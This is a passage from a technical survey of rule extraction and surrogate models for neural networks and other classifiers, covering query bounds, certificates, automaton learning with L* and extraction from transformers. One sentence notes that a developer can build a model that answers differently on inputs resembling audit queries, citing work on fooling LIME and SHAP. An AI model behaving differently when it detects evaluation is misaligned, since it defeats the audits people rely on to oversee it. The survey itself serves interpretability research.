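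For a small network with 30 binary inputs, trying every combination of inputs is feasible. At a million queries per second, it takes about 18 minutes. With 60 inputs, it would take about 36,500 years.

Most exceptions are less specific than this. If the model departs from the rule whenever ten of its inputs have certain values, whatever the others are, then one input in 1,024 is an exception. The number of random queries needed to see one with 95% probability depends on the number of conditions, not on the total number of inputs:

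| Conditions in the exception | Share of inputs | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 3.1 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion |

How much a missed exception matters depends on what the rules are for. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) distinguishes extraction "using" neural networks, which aims at an accurate and readable predictor, from extraction "for" neural networks, which aims to show how a network behaves. If the exception is a mistake by the network, the predictor is better without it, but a description of the network should include it.

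### Would the weights show the exception?

Sometimes the weights make an exception obvious. For example, a ReLU unit that counts the "yes" answers among its 30 inputs and subtracts 29 is on only if all 30 are "yes". An analyst can find the exception by noticing a large weight from this unit to the output.

But many units may produce the exception together. The network in Wurm's hardness proof encodes a logical puzzle, with a few units for each variable and each clause, such as "A or not B or C". An analyst could read every clause from the weights and still not know whether any input satisfies them all and so triggers the exception.

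An analyst with access to the weights can use a solver, a program for logical problems, to search for any input on which the network disagrees with a rule. This is more useful than a membership query and often much faster than checking every input, though not in the worst case. Angluin's paper describes an idealised version, the superset query, which checks whether a proposed set contains every input that gets a certain answer and returns a missing one if it doesn't. If a model refuses only one applicant, a single superset query can identify that applicant.

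### Certificates for single predictions

*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies how many queries it takes to explain a single prediction by finding a certificate. A certificate is a set of an input's values such that every other input with those values gets the same answer. A certificate for one applicant is therefore also a rule that may cover many others. A model's certificate complexity, written k, is the number of values needed to certify the input that is hardest to certify.

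The number of queries depends heavily on whether the model is monotone, meaning that changing an input from "no" to "yes" can never turn an approval into a refusal. Suppose a monotone model has six inputs, each phrased so that "yes" is favourable. It approves applicants who have a high income and no missed payment, or a guarantor and collateral. One approved applicant has everything except collateral. An algorithm that Angluin described in 1988 finds a certificate by changing the favourable facts to "no" one at a time:

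| Fact changed to "no" | Model's answer | What to do with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Refuse | Restore it |
| Low debt | Approve | Leave it out |
| No missed payment | Refuse | Restore it |
| Steady job | Approve | Leave it out |
| Guarantor | Approve | Leave it out |

The result is "if an applicant has a high income and no missed payment, then approve". Five queries prove that this holds for every applicant, because "no" is the least favourable value for each fact left out. Checking a rule on a perceptron also relied on least favourable values, but the analyst had to know the signs of the weights, whereas here it is enough to know that the model is monotone. One pass through the facts is enough, because a fact that was necessary alongside others is still necessary after some of the others are removed.

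This algorithm needs at most n queries for n inputs. No method that changes one input at a time can do much better, even if k is 1. Suppose an applicant answers "yes" to a million questions, and the output depends on only one of them. Changing the answers one by one may take a million queries. Changing half of them at once shows which half contains the one that matters, and repeating this finds it in 20 queries.

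Blanc and colleagues use this freedom to certify any monotone model with on the order of k⁸·log n queries. They fix the most influential inputs first, until the answer no longer depends on the rest, and use Angluin's algorithm only to trim the result. The eighth power makes this more a theoretical advance than a practical one. For a million inputs and k = 5, the formula gives about 7.8 million queries even before any constant factor, which is more than Angluin's algorithm needs. Meghal Gupta and Naren Manoj soon reduced the order to k·log n, which is the best possible.

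For models that need not be monotone, the number of queries grows exponentially with k:

| What the analyst can do | Queries or examples that are enough | Queries or examples that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Query a monotone model, changing one input at a time | n | Order n |
| Query a monotone model freely | Order k·log n | Order k·log n |
| Query any model freely | Order 2ᵏ·k·log n | Order 2ᵏ + k·log n |
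| See random examples from a monotone model | Order 2ᵏ·k·log n | Order 2ᵏ + k·log n |

Suppose a model refuses only applicants who match a pattern on k of its inputs. A random query matches the pattern with probability 1/2ᵏ, so finding a match takes 2ᵏ random queries on average. Until then, every answer is "approve" and the analyst learns almost nothing about which inputs matter. The model with 30 inputs and a single exception is the extreme case, where k = 30.

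Neither monotonicity nor the ability to choose inputs helps enough on its own, and the last row shows this for monotonicity. The analyst also has to know from another source that the model is monotonic, because queries can reveal a violation, but confirming that there is none may again take every possible input. A developer can guarantee monotonicity by building a ReLU network with no negative weights between units.

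Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, obtain a similar saving for the related problem of finding the smallest set of changes that would reverse a decision. With 1,000 yes/no inputs and a nearest reversal three changes away, trying every set of up to three changes could take about 167 million queries. For monotone models, their algorithm needs on the order of S^O(Δ)·log n queries, where Δ is the number of changes and S is the largest number of inputs, for any one applicant, that could each reverse the decision alone. If S is small, the total number of inputs, n, hardly matters.

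Access to the weights gives another way to find certificates for models that are not monotone. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) assumes a full description of the model and a solver for logical puzzles. Its algorithm finds a certificate with on the order of k⁵ values for any case. It repeatedly fixes the input that most often changes the answer when flipped, measured on a sample in which half the cases get each answer. If one answer is very rare, random queries cannot supply such a sample, but the solver can construct cases that get the rare answer. The method is fast only if the solver is, and without a solver, no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP.

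Even this method is not guaranteed to find the shortest explanation for a given applicant. The same paper proves that finding a certificate even roughly as short as the shortest one is extremely hard.

### What approximate certificates gain

Accepting a few errors removes the exponential cost for most inputs. An ε-error certificate for an input x is a set S of its values such that

Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y agrees with x on S] ≤ ε,

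where f is the model and y is a random input. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, find such certificates for any model with yes/no inputs. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no conditions.
2. Among inputs that meet the conditions so far, find the feature that, once fixed, makes the model's answer most stable when the other features change at random.
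3. Add this feature's value in x as a condition, and return to step 2 until the set depth is reached.
4. Draw random inputs that meet all the conditions, and query the model to check how many get a different answer.

Steps 1 to 3 follow one path through a decision tree without building the rest of it. A tree with 30 levels can have more than a billion leaves, but an applicant's path has only 30 tests. Explanations for different applicants come from the same tree, so they are more consistent with each other than separate local explanations are.

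The algorithm may fail on a share δ of inputs. For the others, certificate size grows polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the average certificate complexity, and the number of queries grows polynomially with those three quantities and the number of features. The theorem does not give the exponents. Anchors uses a greedy search that has no such guarantee, and on some models it returns nearly every feature when two would be enough.

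Approximate certificates can also be much shorter than exact ones. Suppose a model with 30 yes/no inputs approves everyone with a steady job except 29 applicants. Each of the 29 gave the same answers as Anna, an approved applicant with a steady job, except for one answer about something else. An exact certificate for Anna has to list all 30 answers. The approximate certificate "steady job" is wrong for only one in 18.5 million applicants with steady jobs, and most readers would prefer it. But it doesn't help explain why any of the 29 were refused.

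The random inputs in the definition come from the uniform distribution, so a condition that is right for 99% of uniformly drawn applicants may be right for far fewer real ones. In a later paper on counterfactuals, the same group calls the assumption of uniform inputs and the errors "significant limitations".

### Limits from complexity theory and cryptography

Finding the rules can also take too much computation. According to Zhou, *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) showed that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, as is learning them directly from data. So unless P = NP, training a network first does not generally make the rules easy to find.

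Finding the smallest set of "and" rules is hard even with a complete table of inputs and outputs. *Minimizing DNF Formulas* describes a greedy method that, at worst, returns on the order of log N times as many rules as necessary, where N is the number of table entries. With n yes/no inputs, N is 2ⁿ, so this factor grows in proportion to n.

Other limits come from cryptography. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1991) studies a learner that sees random labeled examples, makes membership queries, and then predicts the target's answer on a new random input. It proves that no fast learner can succeed on all logical formulas, or on all networks of on/off units with a certain fixed number of layers, if at least one of three number theory problems is hard: inverting RSA encryption, factoring a certain kind of number, or recognising squares modulo a composite number.

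Their argument treats the decryption program of an encryption system as the target. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires a secret key. The learner can produce any number of labeled examples by encrypting random bits, and a membership query is equivalent to having an encrypted message of its choice decrypted. Some systems are secure even against attackers who can do both, provided the assumption holds. A learner who could correctly predict the decryption of a new encrypted message three times out of four would break such a system.

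This rules out quickly finding any surrogate, readable or not. An analyst with the weights would already have a complete description of the target, including the secret key, though probably not a readable one.

A second result, by Angluin and Kharitonov, concerns lists of "and" rules. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, even with a circuit designed specially for each input size. Under this assumption, membership queries make no essential difference. Either a fast learner can predict such lists without queries, at least for targets and distributions of limited complexity, or no fast learner can predict them even with queries.

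The proof attaches a digital signature to every input, which only someone with a secret key can produce. The target answers "no" whenever the signature is invalid. The random examples have valid signatures, but an analyst who makes up a new input can't sign it, so the answer is "no" whatever the rules are. This construction is artificial, but a similar problem arises in practice, where a model's answers to unrealistic inputs may reveal little about how it treats realistic ones.

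The proof depends on a distribution that the learner cannot sample. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help when the learner can sample the distribution. Jeffrey Jackson showed in 1994 that they do help for the uniform distribution, using a fast algorithm that learns lists of "and" rules from membership queries. The algorithm returns a weighted vote of many parity checks (whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are true), which is hardly readable.

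Membership queries also help when there are few rules. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) considers targets with on the order of log n "and" rules, where n is the number of inputs. That is about ten rules for 1,000 inputs. Fast algorithms can learn these targets from membership and equivalence queries together, but no fast algorithm can learn them from equivalence queries alone if the surrogate must also be a list of "and" rules.

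The good results of methods like TREPAN are consistent with these theorems, which show that no fast method works on every target. A network trained on loan records is unlikely to compute anything like a decryption program. Still, the theorems mean that a method that worked well on six datasets has no general guarantee of working on a seventh.

A simple fidelity test would also expose this kind of failure, because a surrogate for a decryption program would agree with the program on only about half of new messages. Rare exceptions are harder to notice, because a surrogate that misses them still gets an excellent fidelity score.

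### Which inputs should the analyst use?

An exception that is rare under uniform sampling may be common in practice. If 1% of real applicants give the same 30 answers, 300 real records will probably include that combination, while a million uniform queries will probably miss it. Conversely, a model may behave strangely on millions of combinations that no applicant will ever have.

The distribution matters even with two features. Suppose a network refuses applicants who have both a low income and no savings, and approves everyone else. The two features are strongly correlated among real applicants. An analyst could use real records, draw each feature separately from its observed frequency, or give every combination the same probability (all numbers are invented):

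| Applicant | Network's answer | Real data | Feature by feature | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no savings | Refuse | 18% | 4% | 25% |
| Low income, some savings | Approve | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| Higher income, no savings | Approve | 2% | 16% | 25% |
| Higher income, some savings | Approve | 78% | 64% | 25% |

In the real data, 20% of applicants have a low income and 20% have no savings. Drawing the features separately keeps these frequencies but makes the combination of the two much too rare (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). Four possible surrogates then have the following fidelity:

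| Surrogate | Real data | Feature by feature | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if income is low | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| Approve everyone | 82% | 96% | 75% |
| Refuse if income is low or there are no savings | 96% | 68% | 50% |
| Refuse if income is low and there are no savings | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the surrogate may test only one feature, the best-fitting rule on real data is "refuse if income is low". On feature-by-feature samples, the best-fitting rule is "approve everyone", which is wrong about every applicant the network refuses. An analyst who also measured fidelity on feature-by-feature samples would get 96% and might be satisfied with that rule.

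The last surrogate is exact, so the distribution doesn't affect its fidelity. But readable surrogates are usually too small to be exact, and for those the distribution determines which errors count most.

Changing the distribution can alter any surrogate's fidelity by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two distributions assign to each input. Between real data and feature-by-feature sampling, this limit is (14 + 14 + 14 + 14)/2 = 28 percentage points. The "or" rule reaches it, with a fidelity of 96% on one and 68% on the other.

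Real data changes too. If the share of applicants with a low income but some savings rose from 2% to 10% next year, the first surrogate's fidelity would fall from 98% to 90%, even though neither the network nor the surrogate had changed.

TREPAN samples each feature separately, so it can miss correlations such as the one between income and savings. Bastani and colleagues' clusters partly preserve such correlations. Realistic images are even harder to make up. Angluin noted in 1988 that a learner may have trouble generating artificial X-rays with the particular features its queries require.

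A developer can also build a model that answers differently on inputs that look like test queries, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020).

### Real data, fresh tests and revision

Using real, unlabeled records as queries avoids many of these problems, because they contain combinations of features that actually occur. They are less useful for rare cases. If an exception affects one applicant in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 records has only about a 10% chance of including one.

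An analyst can check a particular group by drawing extra records from it and reporting fidelity for that group separately. The PAC bound for a finished surrogate also applies within a group, so 300 matching answers from applicants over 80 give the same assurance about that group as 300 from all applicants give about the whole population. The test records must be new and should be recent enough to reflect current applicants. These checks don't help find exceptions in groups that nobody thought to test.

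A third response is to keep checking the surrogate while the model is in use. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) propose a surrogate that must agree with the model on every recorded observation, and a fixed procedure for revising it when it doesn't. They borrow this requirement from a philosophy of science in which a theory must fit everything observed but need not describe hidden causes.

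Their algorithm, CoBoT, describes the model with boxes. A box is a rule that gives a range for each of up to three features, and the class that the model assigns within those ranges. For each new observation, CoBoT does the following:

1. Query the model for its answer, and use LIME to find up to three features that contributed most to it.
2. Look for a box that uses exactly these features and contains the observation.
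3. If there is such a box and its class matches the model's answer, change nothing.
4. If no box contains the observation, widen an existing box of the right class or add a new one.
5. If the box has the wrong class, break it up and assign its observations to other boxes, adding new ones where necessary.

If two observations match on the chosen features but get different answers, CoBoT allows one more feature per rule and rebuilds everything from the stored records.

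Müller and colleagues tested this on a network with four hidden layers that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes using seven measurements. Of 4,177 observations, 187 (4.5%) led to a revision of the surrogate. The final surrogate had only 20 boxes and agreed with the network on every recorded observation.

The procedure enforces that perfect agreement, so it is no evidence about other snails. Müller and colleagues claim no guarantee for unobserved inputs. The rate of revisions is more informative, because the procedure checks each observation against the boxes before making any change to them. But the 4.5% includes the early stage, when there were hardly any boxes, and cases that no box covered, so it isn't directly a fidelity score. The procedure can add a rare exception to the rules only after it has occurred.

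The method also used about 21 million queries, because LIME queried the network on 5,000 altered copies of each observation. The boxes can't predict the network's answer for a new snail on their own, because someone first has to run LIME on the network to learn which features to look at.

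## How is generality across model classes gained, and where is it lost?

TREPAN only needs the target model to return a label for any input it is given, and Craven attributes the method's generality to this. TREPAN therefore runs unchanged on a random forest or another ensemble (a model that combines the outputs of several others), and on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new applicant the same decision as the most similar past applicant.

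Craven's experiments covered networks with different architectures, activation functions and training methods. In the telephone task, he extracted rules from an ensemble of networks, which he describes as the first time anyone had extracted rules from something other than a single network. Bastani and colleagues later extracted rules from random forests, and Diederich from support vector machines.

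A nearest-neighbour classifier is slow to query because it compares each new case with every stored case, so the time for one query grows with the size of the training set. Craven shows that even such a slow model leaves the bound on TREPAN's running time unchanged if each node uses about as many cases as the training set contains, because the search for a test already takes longer than the queries.

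An analyst can also apply the same learner to part of a model. Holding some features constant gives a tree for one context, such as applicants over 60. An analyst who can see the hidden units can also learn a tree that predicts when one of them switches on.

### What white-box methods require

White-box methods place more conditions on the model. Setiono and Liu's method of 1995, for example, removes weights from the network, rounds its hidden units to a few values and then retrains it. Tresp and Hollatz's method of 1992 requires hidden units that each respond to a single region of the inputs. These and some of the methods from earlier sections compare as follows:

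| White-box method | What the target model must have |
|---|---|
| Most unit-by-unit extraction | Units that are practically on or off |
| Alexander and Mozer's templates | Sigmoid units and discrete inputs |
| Thrun's validity interval analysis | Units with continuous, monotonic curves |
| Blasig's method | Training that pushes weights towards −6, 0 or 6 |
| Setiono and Liu's method | Pruning, rounded hidden units and retraining |
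| Tresp and Hollatz's method | Hidden units that each cover one region |
| NN2Rules | ReLU units and categorical inputs |
| Selecting branches from a random forest | Trees |

The restrictions have benefits. Tresp and Hollatz's method needs no search at all, because each hidden unit's region translates directly into a rule.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that most methods suit shallow networks and assume discrete inputs and outputs. They call a method "portable" in the strict sense if it uses no internal information and works on any network, and in a looser sense if it works without changes to the network or its training. Exact conversion of a ReLU network into a tree is portable in the looser sense because it works on an already trained network, but it can't handle a nearest-neighbour classifier.

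### Does generality make a method slow?

Craven observed in 1996 that the most general methods of the time scaled worst. Thrun's method was the most general but lacked an efficient search, while Alexander and Mozer's searched quickly by making strict assumptions, including that each hidden unit represents something on its own. This pattern is expected, since every assumption about a model rules out possibilities that a search would otherwise have to cover.

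TREPAN avoids this trade-off in terms of computing time by giving up certainty. Thrun's method proves that a rule holds for every input it covers, while a test in TREPAN's tree only has to work well on a sample.

Craven also uses "scalability" to mean how the size of the rules grows with the difficulty of the problem, and TREPAN only partly succeeds in this sense. The analyst can limit the size of the tree, but a larger tree is not always much more faithful. In the promoter and telephone tasks, fidelity hardly rose as the trees grew.

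There is also no theorem for how much computation TREPAN needs to reach a given fidelity. The closest result Craven discusses is from Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour in 1996. They showed that standard tree learners, with small changes, can reach any accuracy if the tree is allowed to grow, provided that for every distribution of inputs at least one of the available tests predicts the target slightly better than chance. This result suits rule extraction quite well because it covers numerical features and does not assume that the target is a small tree. However, it does not establish that the learning is efficient, and a very large tree would be of little use to a reader.

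### What "model-agnostic" takes for granted

Recent papers call a method model-agnostic if it works on any kind of model. Craven was more careful, stating that TREPAN requires the input to be a list of feature values and the output to be one of a set of discrete classes. In practice there are further conditions.

Extracted rules explain a model only if their features mean something to the reader. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, so TREPAN can run on it. But a resulting rule might be "if pixel 412 is brighter than 0.6, then the digit is 7", which doesn't help a reader understand the model. The rules can also fail when the digit moves one pixel to the left, because that shifts every value to a different feature. If TREPAN draws each pixel's value separately, its queries look like random noise rather than digits.

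Raw text has the same problem. If each feature is the word at a certain position, one extra word at the beginning changes all of them. Counting words avoids this but loses their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same counts, so a surrogate that uses only counts must give them the same answer, even if the target model does not.

One solution is to build the input sentences from a template with a few blanks, as Ozaki and colleagues did for BERT. Each way of filling the blanks is a short list of features, so an ordinary tree learner works again. However, the rules apply only to sentences that the template can produce.

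Another solution is to describe each input by concepts that a person would use, such as "striped" or "has four legs". Someone, or another model, then has to label the inputs, and any labeling mistakes affect the rules. The concepts also leave out details that the target model may use. Suppose an image classifier's answers on a collection of pictures are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Share of pictures | Model answers "zebra" |
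|---|---|---|
| Striped, four legs | 10% | 90% |
| Striped, not four legs | 10% | 20% |
| Not striped, four legs | 40% | 5% |
| Neither | 40% | 0% |

A surrogate that sees only these two concepts must give the same answer for every picture in a row. The best it can do is to choose the more common answer each time, which gives a fidelity of

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 1 = 95%.

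More queries can't raise this limit. Only better concepts can.

An extraction method can also be limited by the kind of output it can describe. The exchange-rate network that Craven studied predicted a number, and TREPAN could describe it only after Craven had reduced the prediction to "up" or "down". Trees with a single number in each leaf can describe numeric outputs, but they describe gradual change poorly. Such a tree needs 50 leaves to follow a straight line from 0 to 1 with an error of at most 0.01, while a model tree, which has a linear formula in each leaf, needs only one.

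Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, developed a method to extract model trees from networks with numerical outputs. The queries are the same as before, but the learner is different because information gain depends on class counts and so doesn't apply to numerical outputs. Dancey instead considered tests that reduce the spread of the outputs, or the error of a linear formula fitted to each side of the split.

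Black-box extraction also needs realistic inputs. In the telephone task, invented inputs lowered fidelity because they ignored known links between features. Craven suggested generating inputs from a Bayesian network, a model that records which features depend on which others. Even if the tree learner is general, the analyst would have to build a new generator for each kind of data.

Finally, the hypothesis class must suit the target function. Some functions are hard for trees to represent, even with m-of-n tests. Take a model with 20 yes/no inputs that outputs 1 if an even number of them are "yes". Changing any one input changes the output, so a tree of single-condition tests has to check all 20 inputs on every path, which takes 1,048,576 leaves. A tree with only 15 single-condition tests would be right on exactly half of all inputs. TREPAN's search would have no basis for choosing its first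 condition, because every single condition has an information gain of zero.

Yet the function is simple for a finite automaton, which reads the inputs in order and only has to store whether the number of "yes" answers so far is even or odd.

### Learning an automaton with L*

A finite automaton reads a sequence one letter at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each letter moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and the letter. After the last letter, it accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state it is in. This automaton accepts sequences of a's and b's with an even number of a's:

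| Current state | After a | After b | If the sequence ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Odd | Even | Accept |
| Odd | Even | Odd | Reject |

Automata suit models that process sequences because they can read input of any length, whereas a decision tree needs a fixed list of features. An automaton with two states can process a sequence of three letters or a million.

Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, learns an automaton from membership and equivalence queries. It relies on the fact that two sequences can share a state if no continuation distinguishes them. For example, "b" and "aa" both contain an even number of a's, so whatever follows, the answer is the same for both. The version below follows the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes:

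1. Keep a list of access words, one for each state found so far, and a list of endings. At first, each list contains only the empty word (a sequence with no letters).
2. Take every access word, and every access word with one more letter added. Query the target model on each of these followed by each ending, and record the answers in a table with one row per word.
3. If some row differs from the rows of all access words, its word leads to a new state. Add it to the access words and return to step 2.
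4. Otherwise, build an automaton. Adding a letter to an access word leads to the state with the same row. A state accepts if the model accepts its access word.
5. Make an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, use this to find a new access word and a new ending, and return to step 2.

For "an even number of a's", the only ending needed is the empty word, so the table has a single column of answers:

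| Word | Accepted? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Even |
| a | No | Odd |
| b | Yes | Even |
| aa | Yes | Even |
| ab | No | Odd |

The algorithm starts with the empty word. The row for "a" is different, so "a" becomes an access word. The remaining three rows match existing ones. L* finds the automaton above with five membership queries and one equivalence query.

Counterexamples become necessary when the target is slightly harder. Suppose the model accepts sequences in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. It now rejects "aa", so "aa" looks the same as "a". The first automaton has two states and accepts only sequences with no a's. An equivalence query might return the counterexample "aaa", which the model accepts and the automaton rejects.

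To find the mistake, L* replaces the beginning of "aaa" with the access word for the state that the automaton has reached. After one letter, the automaton is in state "a", and "a" followed by the remaining "aa" is accepted, as it should be. After two letters, the automaton is still in state "a", but "a" followed by the remaining "a" is rejected. So "aa" and "a" must be different states, and the ending "a" distinguishes them. With this new access word and ending, the table becomes:

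| Word | Accepted alone? | Accepted if followed by a? | Same row as |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | |
| a | No | No | |
| aa | No | Yes | |
| b | Yes | No | (empty) |
| ab | No | No | a |
| aaa | Yes | No | (empty) |
| aab | No | Yes | aa |

This gives the right automaton, with three states. In total, L* has used 11 different words and two equivalence queries.

For a target with m states and an alphabet of k letters, the algorithm needs at most m equivalence queries and about

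m²·(1 + k) + m·log₂ n

membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. This is very efficient for small alphabets. But if the "letters" are the 50,000 words and word fragments that a language model might use, even ten states could take about five million queries.

Choosing queries matters because finding the smallest automaton that fits a given list of examples is NP-hard. But Angluin proved that neither membership queries nor equivalence queries alone are enough to learn automata quickly. Membership queries alone fall short for the same reason that rare exceptions are hard to find. If a model accepts only a single "password" of 30 a's and b's, its automaton has just 32 states, but finding the password can take about a billion queries.

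*A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains that, in practice, equivalence queries have to be approximated by tests when a system's interior is unknown. Angluin's random batches work for sequences too, but they require a distribution over sequences, including their lengths. Drawing letters at random is often a poor choice. Over an alphabet of 38 characters, only one random sequence in about 2.1 million ends in ".com", so random tests would be nearly useless for checking a network that recognises email addresses.

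### From recurrent networks to transformers

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies L* to recurrent networks. Such a network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each letter. Membership queries are easy because they only require running the network. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues look inside the network at its hidden state.

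They sort the hidden states into groups and treat each group as a state of a second automaton. Then they follow both automata from the start, letter by letter. If they reach a sequence on which the network and the L* automaton disagree, that sequence is a counterexample. If one group corresponds to two different states of the L* automaton, there must be an ending that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. They add this ending to the sequences that led to the two states and query the network on the results. The answers show either that the L* automaton is wrong, which gives a counterexample, or that the group is too broad, in which case they split it.

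This makes the method eclectic. Every counterexample is genuine because the network's output confirms it. But even when the two automata agree with each other, they may not agree with the network.

Membership queries work without any change on a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The equivalence check has to be adapted, because it sorts a model's internal states into groups and a transformer has no hidden state that it updates from letter to letter. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) groups the activations just before the output layer instead. Another group had trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracted an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then correspond to the internal states of the recurrent network, not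 those of the transformer.

They also had to extend the rule language because some of their transformers gave outputs other than yes/no answers, such as which letters could come next. A Moore machine handles this by attaching any label to a state, not just "accept" or "reject". L* needs little change, since its table can hold labels as easily as yes/no answers.

The experiments tested the method on seven simple languages, with three small single-layer transformers per language, trained on sequences of 32 zeros and ones. Extraction had a limit of 30 seconds. In 19 of 21 runs, the method returned exactly the automaton that the transformer was supposed to have learned.

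An extracted automaton can be correct for the language without describing the transformer. One of the languages contained all sequences with an odd number of ones. Extraction returned the correct automaton for two of the three transformers, but the transformers themselves made their first mistake after about 17 letters on average. On the last ten letters of 100-letter sequences, the extracted automata agreed with the transformers only about half the time. The automata described how the transformers treat short sequences, so a check on short sequences would not have revealed the difference.

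In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on sequences that followed the rules of the language. For three of the languages, the extracted automata were small and mostly faithful, but they lacked the state for sequences that have already broken the rules. The missing state revealed a fault in the transformers that a common accuracy score can miss completely.

### Probabilities and random answers

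L* puts two sequences in the same state only if their rows match exactly, which is a problem when the model outputs probabilities. Suppose a model generates sequences of a's, and the probability of a sequence with n letters is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The table then begins like this:

| Word | Alone | Followed by a | Followed by aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| a | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| aa | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |

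All the rows are different, so L* would add states forever. But each row is half the one above it, and a weighted automaton can use this. It attaches a number to each transition, multiplies the numbers along a path, and adds the results for all paths that fit the sequence. One state is enough here, with a weight of 1/2 for each "a" and 1/2 for stopping.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing transformers as weighted automata. The number of states required is the rank of the full table, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. The usual learner therefore looks for a low-rank approximation of the table instead of matching rows. The full table is infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of its sequences and endings. Even the limited table is impractical for large vocabularies,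 because 50,000 words give 2.5 billion two-word sequences, each with its own row.

Other models give different answers when the same query is repeated. This does little harm to a decision tree, since if 1% of answers are random errors, the best possible fidelity falls to about 99%. A single error can be serious for L*, however. In the example with an even number of a's, one wrong "no" for the word "b" would make the automaton move from "even" to "odd" whenever it reads a b.

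With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 queries, at least one error is almost certain. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of any error to about 1%, if errors are independent. But this takes five times as many queries, and the automaton then describes only the model's most common answers. If the randomness is part of the behaviour, the surrogate has to represent it.

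*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. The surrogate is a Markov chain, an automaton that moves between states with certain probabilities. It is learned from recordings of the agent's actions and results instead of from new queries. The learning algorithm, Alergia, arranges the recorded sequences in a tree and repeatedly merges points whose continuations are statistically similar. This applies the idea behind L* to probabilistic behavior.

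The recordings contain commands and free text, so hardly any step occurs twice and there is no alphabet to learn from. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call this the "vocabulary gap". They close it with a language model that proposes categories for actions and results, merges those with similar meanings, and assigns every step to a category. Inventing the categories takes a powerful model, but a smaller one can assign further steps to them. This grouping deliberately discards detail, so the surrogate can't show any difference between two actions in the same category. The surrogate's quality also depends on the language model, which is itself hard to explain.

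The surrogate and the learner therefore depend on the inputs and outputs, even when the contact with the target model stays the same:

| What the target model does | Surrogate | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns a class to a list of features | Decision tree | TREPAN |
| Assigns a number to a list of features | Model tree | Dancey's method |
| Accepts or rejects a sequence | Finite automaton | L* |
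| Assigns one of several labels to a sequence | Moore machine | An extension of L* |
| Assigns a probability to a sequence | Weighted automaton | Low-rank approximation |
| Acts partly at random | Markov chain | Alergia |

### White-box methods that are also general

Some methods that use a model's interior are also fairly general. Computing gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input, requires access to the weights, but standard software can do it for any model built from differentiable parts. The same program can handle an image network and a transformer. However, gradients give a list of influences rather than a set of rules, and they fail on a random forest because its output is constant between thresholds, which makes nearly all the slopes zero.

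ECLAIRE needs only the activations in each hidden layer, so it doesn't depend on a particular kind of unit. Weiss and colleagues' method works on any recurrent network, and Adriaensen and Maene needed only a new choice of activations to use it on transformers. Unlike TREPAN, these methods can't describe a nearest-neighbour classifier. But they handle some models better, because TREPAN can't process sequences of varying length.

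Methods designed for one kind of model can use information that queries recover only slowly. If a forest contains the test "income above 60,000", anyone who can read the forest sees the threshold immediately. An analyst limited to queries can find it by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 20 queries to locate a threshold between 0 and 1,000,000 to the nearest whole number. This works only if the other inputs are set so that crossing the threshold changes the output. A forest of 100 trees with 50 tests each has up to 5,000 thresholds, and many of them may matter only for unusual combinations of inputs.

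Craven proposed combining the approaches by inspecting a network's weights and structure for useful combinations of features, then giving these to TREPAN as additional features. For example, if a hidden unit in the bank's network compares debt with income, the analyst could add the ratio of the two. The inspection would work only for networks, but TREPAN would still run on any model.

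## What do direct comparisons of black-box and white-box extraction show?

Several studies have run both kinds of extraction on the same trained models. Their results can be used to check the common view that white-box methods are more faithful and black-box methods are faster.

Most of these comparisons put the black-box methods at a disadvantage. In the studies of ECLAIRE, NN2Rules and random forests below, the black-box learners were trained only on the original training inputs, labeled with the model's outputs. Craven found that TREPAN's fidelity was lower on three of six tasks when it didn't generate additional inputs.

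### ECLAIRE against a plain tree learner

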